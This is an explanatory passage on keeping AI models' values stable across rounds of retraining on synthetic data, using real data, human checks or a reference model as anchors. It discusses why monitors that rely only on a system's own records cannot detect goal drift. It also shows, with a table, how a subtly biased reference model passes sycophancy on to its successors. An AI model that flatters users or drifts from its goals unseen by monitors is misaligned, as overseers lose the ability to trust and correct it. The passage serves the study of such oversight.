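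Developers could reuse the same real data in every round of retraining, as Bertrand and colleagues did. In their experiments on images of faces, retraining remained stable when there were fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. On a dataset of small photographs, the same type of model remained stable with equal numbers of synthetic and real images. These experiments measured image quality, and the amount of real data needed to preserve values might be quite different.

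Human judgement can also serve as an anchor. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that it is sometimes impossible to tell from a system's own records whether it has drifted from its goal. If a system that has drifted and one that hasn't leave identical records, no monitor that uses only those records can classify both correctly, and adding more such monitors doesn't help. For example, you can't tell whether a cited paper exists by reading only the paper that cites it. In a chain, judges that all inherited the same bias might agree with one another and still be wrong.

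People cannot check everything, so Li and colleagues calculate how far apart checks can be. If each step is correct with probability at least p, given that the earlier ones were, a run of L steps is entirely correct with probability at least pᴸ. With p = 0.95, checks can be up to 13 steps apart if the whole run must have at least a 50% chance of being correct. This formula treats each step as right or wrong and does not account for deviations that grow between checks.

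In the worked example, we can instead calculate the spacing between corrections from the map. Developers who correct every third generation need a pull of 0.57 to ensure that no deviation is larger after one correction than it was after the previous one. Those who correct every sixth generation need a pull of 0.64. Deviations can still grow between corrections.

Human checks take time and can introduce errors. Li and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which humans working with AI did better than humans alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. The strength of a human anchor therefore needs to be measured.

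### When the reference is wrong

An anchor also preserves the errors of its reference. Suppose that developers choose a reference model whose answers show no sycophancy, without noticing that it has one unit of judging bias. If they pull every successor in the worked example towards this model, the chain settles at these levels:

| Pull α | Sycophancy | Judging bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.09 |
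| 0.1 | 1.69 | 0.36 |
| 0.33 | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the anchor, both deviations would eventually disappear. With it, each new model receives some judging bias from the reference, and this bias creates sycophancy that the reference does not have, so testing only the reference model's answers would not reveal the problem. A pull of 0.1 produces more sycophancy than a pull of 0.5 because it supplies enough bias to sustain the sycophancy but removes the sycophancy too slowly.

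Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a related result for retraining with an outside verifier that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. In their linear model, the chain converges to the verifier's estimate of the truth. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the chain ends up because, in this model, an error would persist without a verifier.

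Early progress can be misleading because a slightly biased verifier can help at first by removing random errors, while its own bias accumulates. In one experiment, an image generator that had trained on only 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds with a verifier trained on 60,000. Its error score fell to 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on all 60,000. With weaker verifiers, the improvement stopped early or reversed.

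Developers can correct a reference when they find a fault in it, but someone must decide what counts as a fault. Li and colleagues would reserve that decision for the people or institutions with authority over the system, and they acknowledge that their framework cannot establish whether the chosen standard is legitimate. Until someone updates the reference, the anchor also pulls models back from deliberate improvements. With a pull of 0.33, each generation loses a third of the progress it inherits.
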